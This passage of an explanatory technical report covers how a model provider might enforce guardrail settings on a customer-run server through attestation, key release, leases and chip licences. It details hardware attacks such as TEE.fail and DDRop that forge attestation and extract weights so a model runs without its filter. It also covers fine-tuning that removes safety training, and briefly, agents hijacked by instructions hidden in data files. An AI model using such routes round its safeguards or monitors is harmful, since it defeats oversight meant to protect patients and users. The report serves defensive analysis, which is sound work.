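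The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine. The sum is still small, at about $138 over a 30-day month instead of $7.50. These figures are a poor guide to the hospital's costs, because the servers ran neither the agent's model nor the classifier, both of which the wrapper called over the internet.

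The statement therefore shows only that the wrapper sent the message to an outside service that offers Llama Guard 3, not which model that service ran. The hospital's provider can avoid this weakness by putting the classifier inside the confidential virtual machine, where the measurements can cover it. Nobody measures the agent either, and it might bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

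Proof that the filter ran also doesn't show that the answer is safe, because the filter can miss harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 catches 54% of unsafe messages, and 59% of its alarms are correct, which gives it an F1 score of 0.56 (a perfect filter scores 1). When it misses a harmful answer, the resulting statement looks just as valid as the statement for a harmless one. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

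The other important limit is that the design requires trust in Amazon, which owns the server, runs the software that isolates the enclave and signs the statements. The hospital's provider has no such third party and must rely on chips that the hospital can open. If the hospital rented servers from Amazon, the provider could use Jin and colleagues' design almost unchanged, but the hospital's data would leave its premises.

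### Attesting test results and processing steps

A provider might also want to prove how well its filter works. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests inside a TEE. The model's owner sends the model and the auditor sends the test questions, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs the score along with hashes of the model and the test, and anyone can look up the result in a public log. Later, when a user sends a request, another TEE confirms that it has loaded the audited model and signs each answer.

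The hospital's provider could have the classifier and the threshold audited together. A regulator could then see how many dangerous messages version 6 and version 7 each catch. An audit shows more than Proof-of-Guardrail does, but the auditor has to repeat it whenever the provider changes the filter.

The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU. It ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The factor of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Judging by Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell measurements, the overhead could now be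 much smaller.

Chantasantitam and colleagues extend the method from tests to other steps in a model's lifecycle, which they call property attestation. Their system can prove, for example, that a model was made by fine-tuning (further training) a given model on a given data set, or that an answer came from a certain model and conversation. It puts hashes of the inputs and outputs, and a reference to the operation, into the data field of an Intel quote. Users can link proofs, so that one shows where a classifier came from and the next shows that it produced a certain score.

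They report that common operations on an H100 took less than 11% longer than in a confidential virtual machine without the proofs. Producing the signed evidence took about a second in their data-processing tests. That delay is negligible for a training run but too long for a filter that must sign a statement for every chat message. Their design also does not cover physical attacks, which the hospital could carry out.

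### Attesting what an agent does

All of these methods identify software and data, but an AI agent can behave badly even with the right software and settings. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Knowing which agent is running therefore does not guarantee what it will do.

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring an AI agent's actions instead. Their system, AEGIS, protects shared supercomputers against agents that an outsider has hijacked, for instance by hiding instructions in a data file. Each agent gets a list of the files, network addresses and tools it may use. A monitor on each computer records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent breaks a rule, the verifier can slow it down, suspend it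 or end its job.

When evidence was sent every second, AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues tested, typically in less than a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless tasks they tried. In one experiment, the rules alone caught 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. Li and colleagues designed both AEGIS and the attacks, so detection rates may be lower against an attacker who studies the rules first.

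AEGIS assumes that the defender controls the computers and that the attacker has no administrator access. The hospital's administrator could switch off the monitor, so the provider would have to put it inside the confidential virtual machine, where the launch measurement would show that it is present. The monitor could then observe what the agent does inside that machine, but not what the hospital does with the answers.

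### Proofs without trusted hardware

The methods described so far all depend on a company such as Intel, NVIDIA or Amazon. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. Whoever runs the model also produces a mathematical proof that the output follows from a given input and set of weights. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights. If the hospital changed the threshold or the classifier, it could not produce a valid proof for version 7, whatever it did to its hardware.

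The drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of inference as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, and in April 2026 Bicakci still considered them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. One of the faster systems, zkLLM, which researchers at the University of Waterloo published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a hospital with one request per second would need about 900 such systems running in parallel to prove each one, though newer systems may be faster.

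A provider could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. At one request per second, the hospital would handle 86,400 a day, and proving one in a thousand at 15 minutes each would take a single system about 22 hours. The hospital would have to commit to a log of all its requests and answers before it learned which ones the provider had chosen. This would catch regular cheating after the fact, but only on requests the hospital had logged.

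Zero-knowledge proofs also suit the hospital's situation badly because the party producing the proof needs the weights in readable form, even though the proof hides them from the verifier. The hospital would therefore hold a readable copy of the model and could run it without the filter whenever nobody asked for a proof.

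## Withholding the model until the settings are in place

An attestation report can show the provider that the hospital is still running version 6, but it cannot make the hospital stop. If the hospital already has a readable copy of the model, the provider can only complain or go to court. With key release, the provider delivers the weights encrypted, and a machine gets the decryption key only after it proves that it runs approved software with approved settings. If the hospital sets the threshold to 0.60, its machine does not get the key and the hospital cannot read the weights.

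Key release also changes who is harmed when a message does not arrive. An administrator can keep the old threshold by blocking a new settings file, but blocking the request for the key leaves the hospital without a model.

### NVIDIA's design for licensed models

NVIDIA's template for running licensed models on customers' servers, last updated in June 2026, divides the work among several parties. A hospital with its own servers takes two of the roles.

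| Party | What it controls | What it should not have | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the virtual machine's image and the key-release policy | Access to the customer's systems and stored data | The provider |
| Data owner | Who may use the service, which data go in and what it logs | Readable weights or the model's key | The hospital's management |
| Platform operator | The servers, their firmware, the network and the launch | Readable weights, the model's key or the virtual machine's memory | The hospital's IT department |
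| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The attestation program and the measuring tools | The model's key, unless it also runs the key service | Fortanix, in NVIDIA's worked example |
| Key-release authority | The accepted measurements and the service that holds the key | Control of the host | Depends on the contract |

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out nine steps, which would go like this at the hospital:

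1. The provider builds and signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the model and writes a policy for releasing the key. It loads the key and the policy into a key-management service (KMS), a system that stores keys and decides which requests for them to grant.
2. The IT department sets up the firmware, the host's operating system, the launch software and the GPU's confidential mode.
3. The IT department starts the provider's image on the approved hardware.
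4. The verifier sends a nonce, and a program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy.
6. The part of the KMS that handles requests, called the key broker, confirms who is asking and that the verifier approved.
7. The KMS sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
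8. The virtual machine decrypts the model inside protected memory.
9. The inference server starts to accept requests.

The check in step 5 is strict. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a trial for new installations in which the virtual machine must not get the key if its disk image or number of processors differs from the approved build. The hospital's IT department therefore could not even give the virtual machine more processors without asking the provider.

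The same strictness can enforce settings. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* says that a change to any "policy-relevant configuration" changes the measurements, and somebody has to approve the new ones before the KMS releases keys again. An administrator who edits 0.30 in the image gets no key. But the image in NVIDIA's design contains the inference server, a few supporting programs and "nothing else", and guardrails are outside the design's scope. A provider that followed the design exactly would protect an unfiltered model. To bind the hospital to version 7, the provider has to put the classifier, the filter and the settings inside the image too.

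If the provider prefers to load settings after launch, the filter should load version 7 and record its hash in the settings register before the virtual machine requests the key. In the toy example, the policy would then require a launch measurement of 17 and a register value of 30. If the virtual machine requested the key first, the KMS would release it without any evidence of which version the filter would load.

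According to NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions*, this approach requires the provider to build, harden and update a whole operating-system image, and a customer who wants to spread the service over many servers must write its own software to do so.

### Who runs the key-management service

In NVIDIA's procedure, the provider loads its keys into a KMS on the customer's premises. This lets a hospital restart its server at night without an outside connection. But the machine that checks whether the hospital should receive the key may then be in the hospital's own server room.

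NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* addresses this by having the provider set the policy for the model's key while the customer maintains the infrastructure and keeps it available. The worked example uses software from Fortanix, which offers the KMS as a hosted service or as an installation the customer manages.

That split holds only if the hospital can't use its control of the infrastructure to change the policy or take the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that anyone who can edit a KMS's policy can in effect decrypt the model. It adds that the assurance also fails if anyone other than the model's owner controls the KMS and only software protects it. If the hospital's KMS ran on an ordinary server, the administrator could add 14, the toy measurement of the image with version 6, to the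 list of accepted values. Or the administrator could ignore the policy, copy the key from the server's memory, decrypt the weights and run the model with no filter.

The scheme binds the hospital only if the provider, or a third party that does not take orders from the hospital, administers the KMS. Only that administrator can be allowed to change the policy, export keys or restore backups. If the KMS is on the hospital's premises, it also has to run in a hardware security module or a trusted execution environment that the hospital's IT department cannot access, and the provider should check that hardware before loading the key. The hospital can keep control of the power switch and a copy of the audit log.

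| Where the KMS runs | Who can change its policy | Does it bind the hospital? | What happens if the internet connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server in the hospital | In practice, the hospital's administrator | No | Restarts still work |
| Protected hardware in the hospital | The provider | Yes, if the policy expires and old copies do not work | Restarts work until the policy expires |
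| The provider's own premises | The provider | Yes, whenever a machine asks for the key | The virtual machine cannot restart |
| An outside company | Whoever holds the administrator's account | Yes, if the hospital has no such account | The virtual machine cannot restart |

The condition in the second row is necessary because the hospital can cut the KMS off from the provider. If the provider withdraws its approval of version 6 on 1 June and the message never arrives, the KMS keeps releasing the key under May's policy. Restoring a backup from May has the same effect. The policy therefore needs an expiry date and a monotonic counter, just as a settings file does.

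Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run a KMS when the model is in a rented data centre. The cloud company's own KMS is the most convenient, but its policies could be bypassed by the cloud company or by a thief who took over the model owner's account. Running a KMS on the owner's own machine avoids this danger, but the owner then has to write the check of attestation reports itself, which is easy to get wrong. The KMS can also run inside the same protected environment as the model, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND report on protecting model weights as effectively requiring this third option for models that need the two highest levels of security. They also suggest keeping the KMS of an especially risky model offline except when a machine has to decrypt the weights, which would mean that the hospital had to schedule every restart in advance.

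Old approvals are another weak point. If the provider replaces a flawed image but leaves its measurement on the accepted list, an attacker can start the old image, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". An image with old settings poses the same problem, even if it has no flaw. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, from a companion design for containers (a lighter way of packaging software), advises preserving "rollback values" when the image changes. This is a sensible precaution against a bad update, but a provider of safety settings should keep those values in an archive and remove them from the accepted list.

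### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA lists threats that the design does not cover, and two of them concern the hospital more than the provider. The provider could supply a malicious image, and the application could log patients' data. The hospital needs a reason to trust the image, because it did not build it and cannot log in to it. NVIDIA suggests a source code review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, which anyone can repeat and compare with the original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider access to the source code necessary for all parties, because whoever builds the image could hide functions in it.

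If the hospital is allowed to inspect the image, it can read any settings inside. A provider that wants to keep a list of forbidden compounds secret therefore has to send it separately, in an encrypted file that the virtual machine can open only after attestation.

The other exclusions help an operator who wants to get around the settings. The inference server could contain an error that lets an attacker take control of it with a specially written request. By then the key is inside the virtual machine, so the attacker could copy the weights or change the threshold, and the next report would still show the right measurements. Such errors are less likely in a small image with few programs.

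A dishonest or careless administrator of the verifier or the KMS can approve an image with a threshold of 0.60, and the rest of the system will then work as designed. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring two people to sign each policy change, as The Update Framework does for settings files.

The list also includes side channels, physical attack and denial of service. Denial of service only stops the model, but physical attack is a serious gap here because the hospital has the server in its own building.

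### Hiding the weights and enforcing the settings

Most of this work aims to keep the model secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set two goals that they treat as independent: to hide the weights from the company that runs the machine, and to hide users' messages from everyone else. Their protected program is a general loader that can decrypt and run many models. The paper requires the loader to leak nothing but does not require it to refuse harmful requests. If the hospital's provider released its key to such a loader, the weights would stay hidden, but the pharmacist's question about a lethal dose would go straight to the model.

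The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype that comes closer to enforcing limits. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, built it with the startup Mithril Security for owners who lease a model to a borrower they do not trust. The borrower runs the model on its own machines inside Intel's SGX, which keeps the weights hidden from the borrower. The owner gets reliable figures on the borrower's usage and an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The institute suggested that countries such as the United States could lease advanced models to their allies this way. It acknowledged that the prototype was not ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors without a GPU and certain hardware attacks still needed a remedy.

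The prototype limits how much and for how long the borrower can use the model, but not what the borrower can use it for. Like the usage meter, a content filter would need to be inside the measured program and in the path of every request.

A provider can hide the weights without enforcing any settings. But to enforce settings for long, it must also hide the weights, because an operator with a readable copy can run it elsewhere. This makes the scheme brittle when a provider has many customers. If one of them extracts and publishes the weights, all the others can use that copy to avoid the provider's policies for their servers.

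### Leases

The KMS can stop a machine from using the model only when the machine requests the key. If the provider disables a key, NVIDIA expects decryption to fail when the virtual machine boots or the service starts. A virtual machine that is already running has the decrypted model in memory and does not need to request the key again. If the hospital received the key in May, under version 6, and never restarts the server, it can keep the threshold of 0.60 all year.

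A lease closes this gap by giving the attested program permission to run for a fixed period. If the provider does not renew the lease by the end of that period, the program stops answering and erases the model from memory. At each renewal the provider can demand a new attestation report, and from 1 June it can choose to renew only for machines that have installed version 7. The program also needs a clock that the operator cannot turn back.

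Suppose the lease lasts 30 days and the program renews it only at the end. If the provider withdraws permission, the hospital can keep using the model until the lease expires, which could be almost at once or up to 30 days later, depending on how recently the lease was renewed. If the withdrawal comes at a random time, the average is 15 days. In a dispute, the timing is probably not random. If the program allows early renewals, a hospital that expects to lose its permission can ask for a renewal the day before.

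Renewing only at the end also means that a network fault on the last day stops the service. Renewing earlier gives the hospital time to fix a fault, but it also lets the service run longer after a withdrawal. If a lease lasts L days and the program renews it every r days, the service can run for between L − r and L days after a withdrawal, with an average of L − r/2. It will survive any outage shorter than L − r days.

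| Length of lease | Renewal | Use left after withdrawal | Average | Outage that the service always survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At the end | 0–30 days | 15 days | None |
| 30 days | Every day | 29–30 days | 29.5 days | Up to 29 days |
| 7 days | Every day | 6–7 days | 6.5 days | Up to 6 days |
| 1 day | Every hour | 23–24 hours | 23.5 hours | Up to 23 hours |

The second and third rows show that a provider that renews daily gains little from a 30-day lease unless it expects outages of more than six days. In general, the provider should determine the longest outage the hospital must survive, make the lease slightly longer than that, and renew it as often as practical. A hospital that must get through a three-day holiday weekend without a connection could have a lease of three days and one hour, renewed hourly. After a withdrawal, the lease would have about three days left.

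With a one-day lease, a weekend-long fault in the provider's own renewal service would also stop every customer's model at about the same time. A hospital that uses the model to check drug interactions might reasonably refuse such terms, because losing the model during a shift could harm patients, whereas a few more days with a threshold of 0.60 might not.

### Licences for chips

A lease normally needs a connection for each renewal. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) works out a version that also suits machines with no connection. Two reports had proposed the idea earlier that year as offline licensing. Offline licensing is meant to stop smuggled or stolen AI chips from working and to let a regulator halt the training of a dangerous model. The regulator takes the provider's place, and the licence covers the chip instead of the model.

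The regulator signs each licence, a small file containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts, its firmware checks for a licence with a valid signature, the right identifier and a number higher than any it has used before. It records the number in secure memory, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down while the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence. Because the chip counts cycles, it does not need to track the date. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip.

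The owner can collect the licences by email and carry them to the machine, but this also lets the owner save them up. An owner who has saved twelve monthly licences can run the chip for a year after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator demand signed proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

The chip also has to record which licences it has used. Petrie would store this record in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore, and estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with monthly ones. The limited number of fuses therefore favours longer licences, but these also delay the effect of refusing a new licence. A chip without secure memory could instead send the regulator a random number each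 time it starts and wait for a signed reply, much as in attestation.

The design can run on existing chips if they verify their firmware, reject older versions and have some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. NVIDIA's published description of the H100 suggests that the chip does the first two and has at least a little such memory. Petrie estimated that a prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six. He accepted that people with the right equipment could defeat the design by attacking the hardware, but hoped that few could do so reliably on thousands of chips.

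Development since then has mostly consisted of proposals. In 2025, Petrie and others published a broader proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) still treats FlexHEG as a proposal for governments to take up. In August 2025, NVIDIA publicly rejected putting kill switches in its chips.

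Even a chip that enforced licences perfectly would not enforce the hospital's settings. The licence only controls whether the chip works, and the chip works equally well with a filter at 0.30 or 0.60. But a provider could use the same kind of metering in its own attested program. A signed licence could allow, say, 100,000 requests under version 7. A hospital without a reliable connection could then still use the model, but would need a new licence after using up those requests.

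### Open weights

Many organisations download a model with open weights, which anyone may have, instead of licensing one. According to NVIDIA, keeping a model behind a web interface protects the provider's property, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. With open weights, the provider has no key to withhold. It may publish a settings file with a recommended filter and threshold, but the operator can load the weights into any inference program without that file.

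Running open models is a common way to use AI. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Open models also limit what key release can achieve for other models, because if the hospital's provider is too strict, the hospital can switch to an open model that does the job nearly as well and has no filter.

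The remaining protection is what the provider trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can remove it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own service for customising GPT-3.5 Turbo, so closed models are also vulnerable if customers are allowed to train them further. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute still judged the existing defences insufficient because a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove them.

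To try to make safety training last, some researchers simulate such attacks during training and reward the model for remaining safe afterwards. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards made this way survived thousands of steps of hostile training. Later that year another group, again including Qi, found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them.

A different approach leaves dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to suppress. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this by filtering texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, over ten times better than models with safety training added at the end, and did not get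 worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. The experiment also does not show how much longer an attacker with more data would need.

Gomes concludes that restricting open models mostly drives their users to places where nobody supervises them, and recommends putting safeguards into the hardware. But an operator can run a downloaded model on chips that lack such safeguards, and a great many of these chips are already in use.

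None of these training methods could replace the hospital's settings file. A provider that wanted to change a trained limit would have to publish new weights, and the hospital could keep the old ones. Filtering the training data works for knowledge that few users need, but a hospital pharmacist has to know which dose of a sedative is dangerous for a small child.

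## Attacks by an operator who opens the machine

Attestation, key release and leases all depend on secrets inside a processor that the hospital keeps in its own server room. If the administrator cannot get past the protection with software, a technician can open the server and attach equipment to its circuit board. In the past few years, researchers have carried out such attacks with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars, although companies that rely on trusted execution environments have often argued that they require an expensive laboratory.

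### Voltage faults during startup

If a processor's supply voltage changes sharply for an instant, the processor can store a wrong value or skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects an invalid signature. Researchers have known about such faults since the early 2000s, but Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues complained in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) that chip makers still seemed to forget about them.

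Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's Autopilot computer and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. The chip contained a hidden boot loader that NVIDIA used for testing and disabled before sale. The researchers re-enabled it with a voltage fault, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges and copy the keys that decrypt later stages of the startup software. They warned that an attacker could build the attack into a small implant left in the device.

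In 2023, Berlin researchers described at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress how they had used voltage faults to take full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer. The attack required physical access and, according to press reports, about 600 euros' worth of tools. They could copy any code and user data, and they extracted the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Earlier that year, they had broken into Tesla's infotainment computer and temporarily switched on features that the owner is supposed to pay for. Like the hospital's threshold, those feature switches are settings on a machine that the operator owns.

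Both attacks are several years old, but the chips involved probably remain vulnerable, because a maker cannot rewrite code fixed in a chip it has already sold. Better defences require new chips. IlSoftware.it's *Chip AMD più sicuri* reports that AMD has improved the detection of voltage anomalies in its new Versal TR family and added a separate check for disturbances that affect two supply lines at once. AMD plans to deliver samples in the second half of 2027, so nobody outside the company has tested these defences yet.

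### Why servers gave up replay protection

The recent attacks on servers go after the memory instead of the power supply. They exploit a compromise that processor makers chose deliberately.

Intel's SGX first appeared in personal computers, where it protected only a small amount of memory. Each 64-byte block had a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the encryption as

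ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(address || version number)

where AES is a standard encryption function with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. If a program wrote the same value twice, the ciphertext (the encrypted form) differed. The processor also kept a tree of counters, with the top of the tree on the chip itself, so an attacker could not put back an old block together with its old version number.

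The tree was a problem for servers. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021, that each extra level protects eight times as much memory but requires more memory accesses. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, which is 2,048 times as much. Three more levels would have protected only 512 times as much, so the tree would have needed four, and Intel left it out.

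Server processors from Intel and AMD now use AES-XTS, which mixes the address into the encryption but has no version number. *SecScale* (2024) notes that this is faster and scales better but sacrifices freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it, so an old ciphertext put back at its original address decrypts normally. The encryption is also deterministic, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

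Johnson and colleagues acknowledged in their comparison that the server design protects against software attacks but has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. It keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees a ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data.

Suppose a hospital technician can watch the memory bus, which connects the processor to the memory. If the filter writes its verdict on each message to the same address, the technician can send one harmless and one forbidden message and record the ciphertext of each verdict. From then on, the technician can tell from the bus which of the staff's messages the filter blocks. This is a small gain and does not reveal the threshold.

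A signing key is a better target. Programs that compute digital signatures often look up values in a table whose contents are public, using a secret number to choose the entries. An observer who recognises each entry by its ciphertext can work out the secret number piece by piece, and then the private key. If each lookup reveals four bits, 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number.

### Reading keys from the memory bus

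Chuang and colleagues exploited this weakness in TEE.fail, an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, to record the traffic on DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. An earlier research team had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron to assemble it. The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system, and the hospital can do both.

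On fully updated Intel machines, which Intel itself rated "UpToDate", the researchers extracted the processor-specific key that certifies attestation keys. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked on any computer, even one without a trusted execution environment. In the toy hospital example, an ordinary program could falsely report the launch measurement 17 and the settings register 30 while blocking nothing.

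Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors. A feature of these processors hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from someone reading the memory bus. The result for AMD is narrower because the stolen keys belonged to the program in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system. The key that the hospital's virtual machine uses to connect to the provider might be at similar risk.

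They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a genuine report from another computer's GPU, without having to break the GPU. Normally, the attested software in the virtual machine ensures that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work, but nothing ensures this if the processor's report is forged. The researchers ran a data-analysis tool and an interface for a language model this way. Both passed attestation but had no protection.

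If the hospital did the same, the provider's key-management service would receive two valid reports and send the model's key to an unprotected program. The hospital could then decrypt the weights and run the model without the filter on any machine.

Protecting the attestation keys better would not be enough. All the machines that run Secret, a network for private blockchain contracts, share one master key. Chuang and colleagues got that master key by reading a different key directly from the program on one machine, without touching Intel's attestation software. The provider's decryption key also has to be in the virtual machine's memory at some point.

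Researchers at the same universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, had attacked SGX on older DDR4 memory shortly before. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that this attack also cost less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the attestation key took no more than 45 minutes.

Neither company plans to fix this. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, says the research does not change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

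### Changing what the processor reads

TEE.fail and WireTap only read traffic on the memory bus, but Battering RAM, which researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed in September 2025, interferes with it. Their interposer makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, so that software can reach data it should not. KU Leuven says that the interposer cost less than 50 euros, worked on both Intel and AMD servers, and needed only limited access to the motherboard. The university also says that the attack leaves no trace. On Intel's SGX, it gave the researchers read and write access to protected memory, but it worked only with DDR4. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, lists Battering RAM with TEE.fail among the papers of a 2026 IEEE security conference.

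A year later, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) described a similar attack on DDR5 in *DDRop*. They built an interposer that drops selected writes. The old data stay in memory, and the processor accepts them as current because there is no freshness check. The parts cost $159 per set when ordered for ten sets, excluding labour and development. The attacker has to control the host's software and briefly visit the server once to install the interposer, after which the attack needs only software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

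De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a protected TDX virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt, and copied its memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation intact. The hospital could get the model's weights this way while the provider's own image was running.

They also changed the launch measurement of a virtual machine that they had started themselves. In the earlier toy example, the image with a threshold of 0.60 has a measurement of 14, and the image with a threshold of 0.30 has a measurement of 81. The hospital could start the first image and replace 14 with 81. The hospital's processor would then sign the false value with its genuine key. Checking the settings register would not help either, because a dishonest program can hash version 7 into the register and then ignore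 it.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited. Intel and AMD acknowledge the findings but consider the attack outside their threat models, and the researchers see no simple software fix.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
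| WireTap (2025, DDR4) | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025, DDR4) | Brief access to the motherboard, control of the software | Under 50 euros | Read and write access to SGX memory; also breaks AMD's protection | Out of scope; Intel recommends a stronger memory mode |
| TEE.fail (2025, DDR5) | Physical access, control of the software | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope, no repair planned |
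| DDRop (2026, DDR5) | One brief visit, control of the software | $159 in parts | Memory of an Intel TDX virtual machine, false measurement with a valid signature | Out of scope |

The makers respond differently when an attacker can do similar damage without opening the machine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which uses altered motherboard firmware to read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD added the flaw to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and listed firmware updates for several processor generations. A provider can refuse machines that lack such an update, but it can't do the same for TEE.fail because no update exists.

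Some attacks that first require physical access to the hardware also become possible through software later, so a provider that worries only about technicians today may eventually have to worry about administrators too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only way to extract the seed of the report-signing keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. On consumer PCs, researchers from Birmingham and Durham found that software can rewrite a configuration chip on many memory modules, making one piece of memory appear at two addresses. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports that someone with privileged access can use this to get past company rules for managed computers and read data from Windows' protected enclaves.

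### One stolen key and many false reports

An attestation key extracted from one server can be used to make other machines appear genuine. If the provider releases its model to any genuine Intel processor with the right measurements, someone could buy a used server, extract its key at home and sign reports for a hundred unprotected machines. Honest customers' servers would work as before, but the provider could no longer tell them from the unprotected machines.

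The usual remedy for a stolen key is to revoke its certificate, but someone has to notice the theft first. The forger can copy the expected measurements and the latest security version from a real report, and the signature is valid. Only the software the machine is running differs, and the provider can see that only through the report. The certificate identifies the processor the key came from, so a verifier could become suspicious if one processor seemed to be in several places, but a forger can avoid this by using the key for only one machine.

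The provider could instead refuse whole generations of processors. But TEE.fail works on Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6, so refusing them all would also shut out most honest customers with Intel servers. Intel can also replace keys through an update, because the certifying key depends on the version of the trusted components. However, the researchers extracted their key from a fully updated machine, so an attacker who still has the equipment could presumably extract the replacement too.

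Servers with several processors complicate revocation further. Johnson and colleagues explain that such a server generates its shared keys at random, possibly after delivery, and registers them with Intel. The owner can delete the keys and register new ones, so a revoked server could return under a new identity unless the registration service recognised its processors and refused them.

DDRop does not involve stealing a key, so the only thing to revoke is the hospital's own certificate. Even quick revocation may come too late, because the hospital needs only one successful forgery to get the model's key, and revoking the certificate afterwards does not take back the weights.

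### How far the defences help

Since TEE.fail, some blockchain services that rely on trusted execution environments have begun to check where the hardware is. In the simplest check, a cloud company confirms that a particular processor is in its data centre. Another method measures how quickly a machine replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests location checks to show that AI chips have not been smuggled into countries under export controls.

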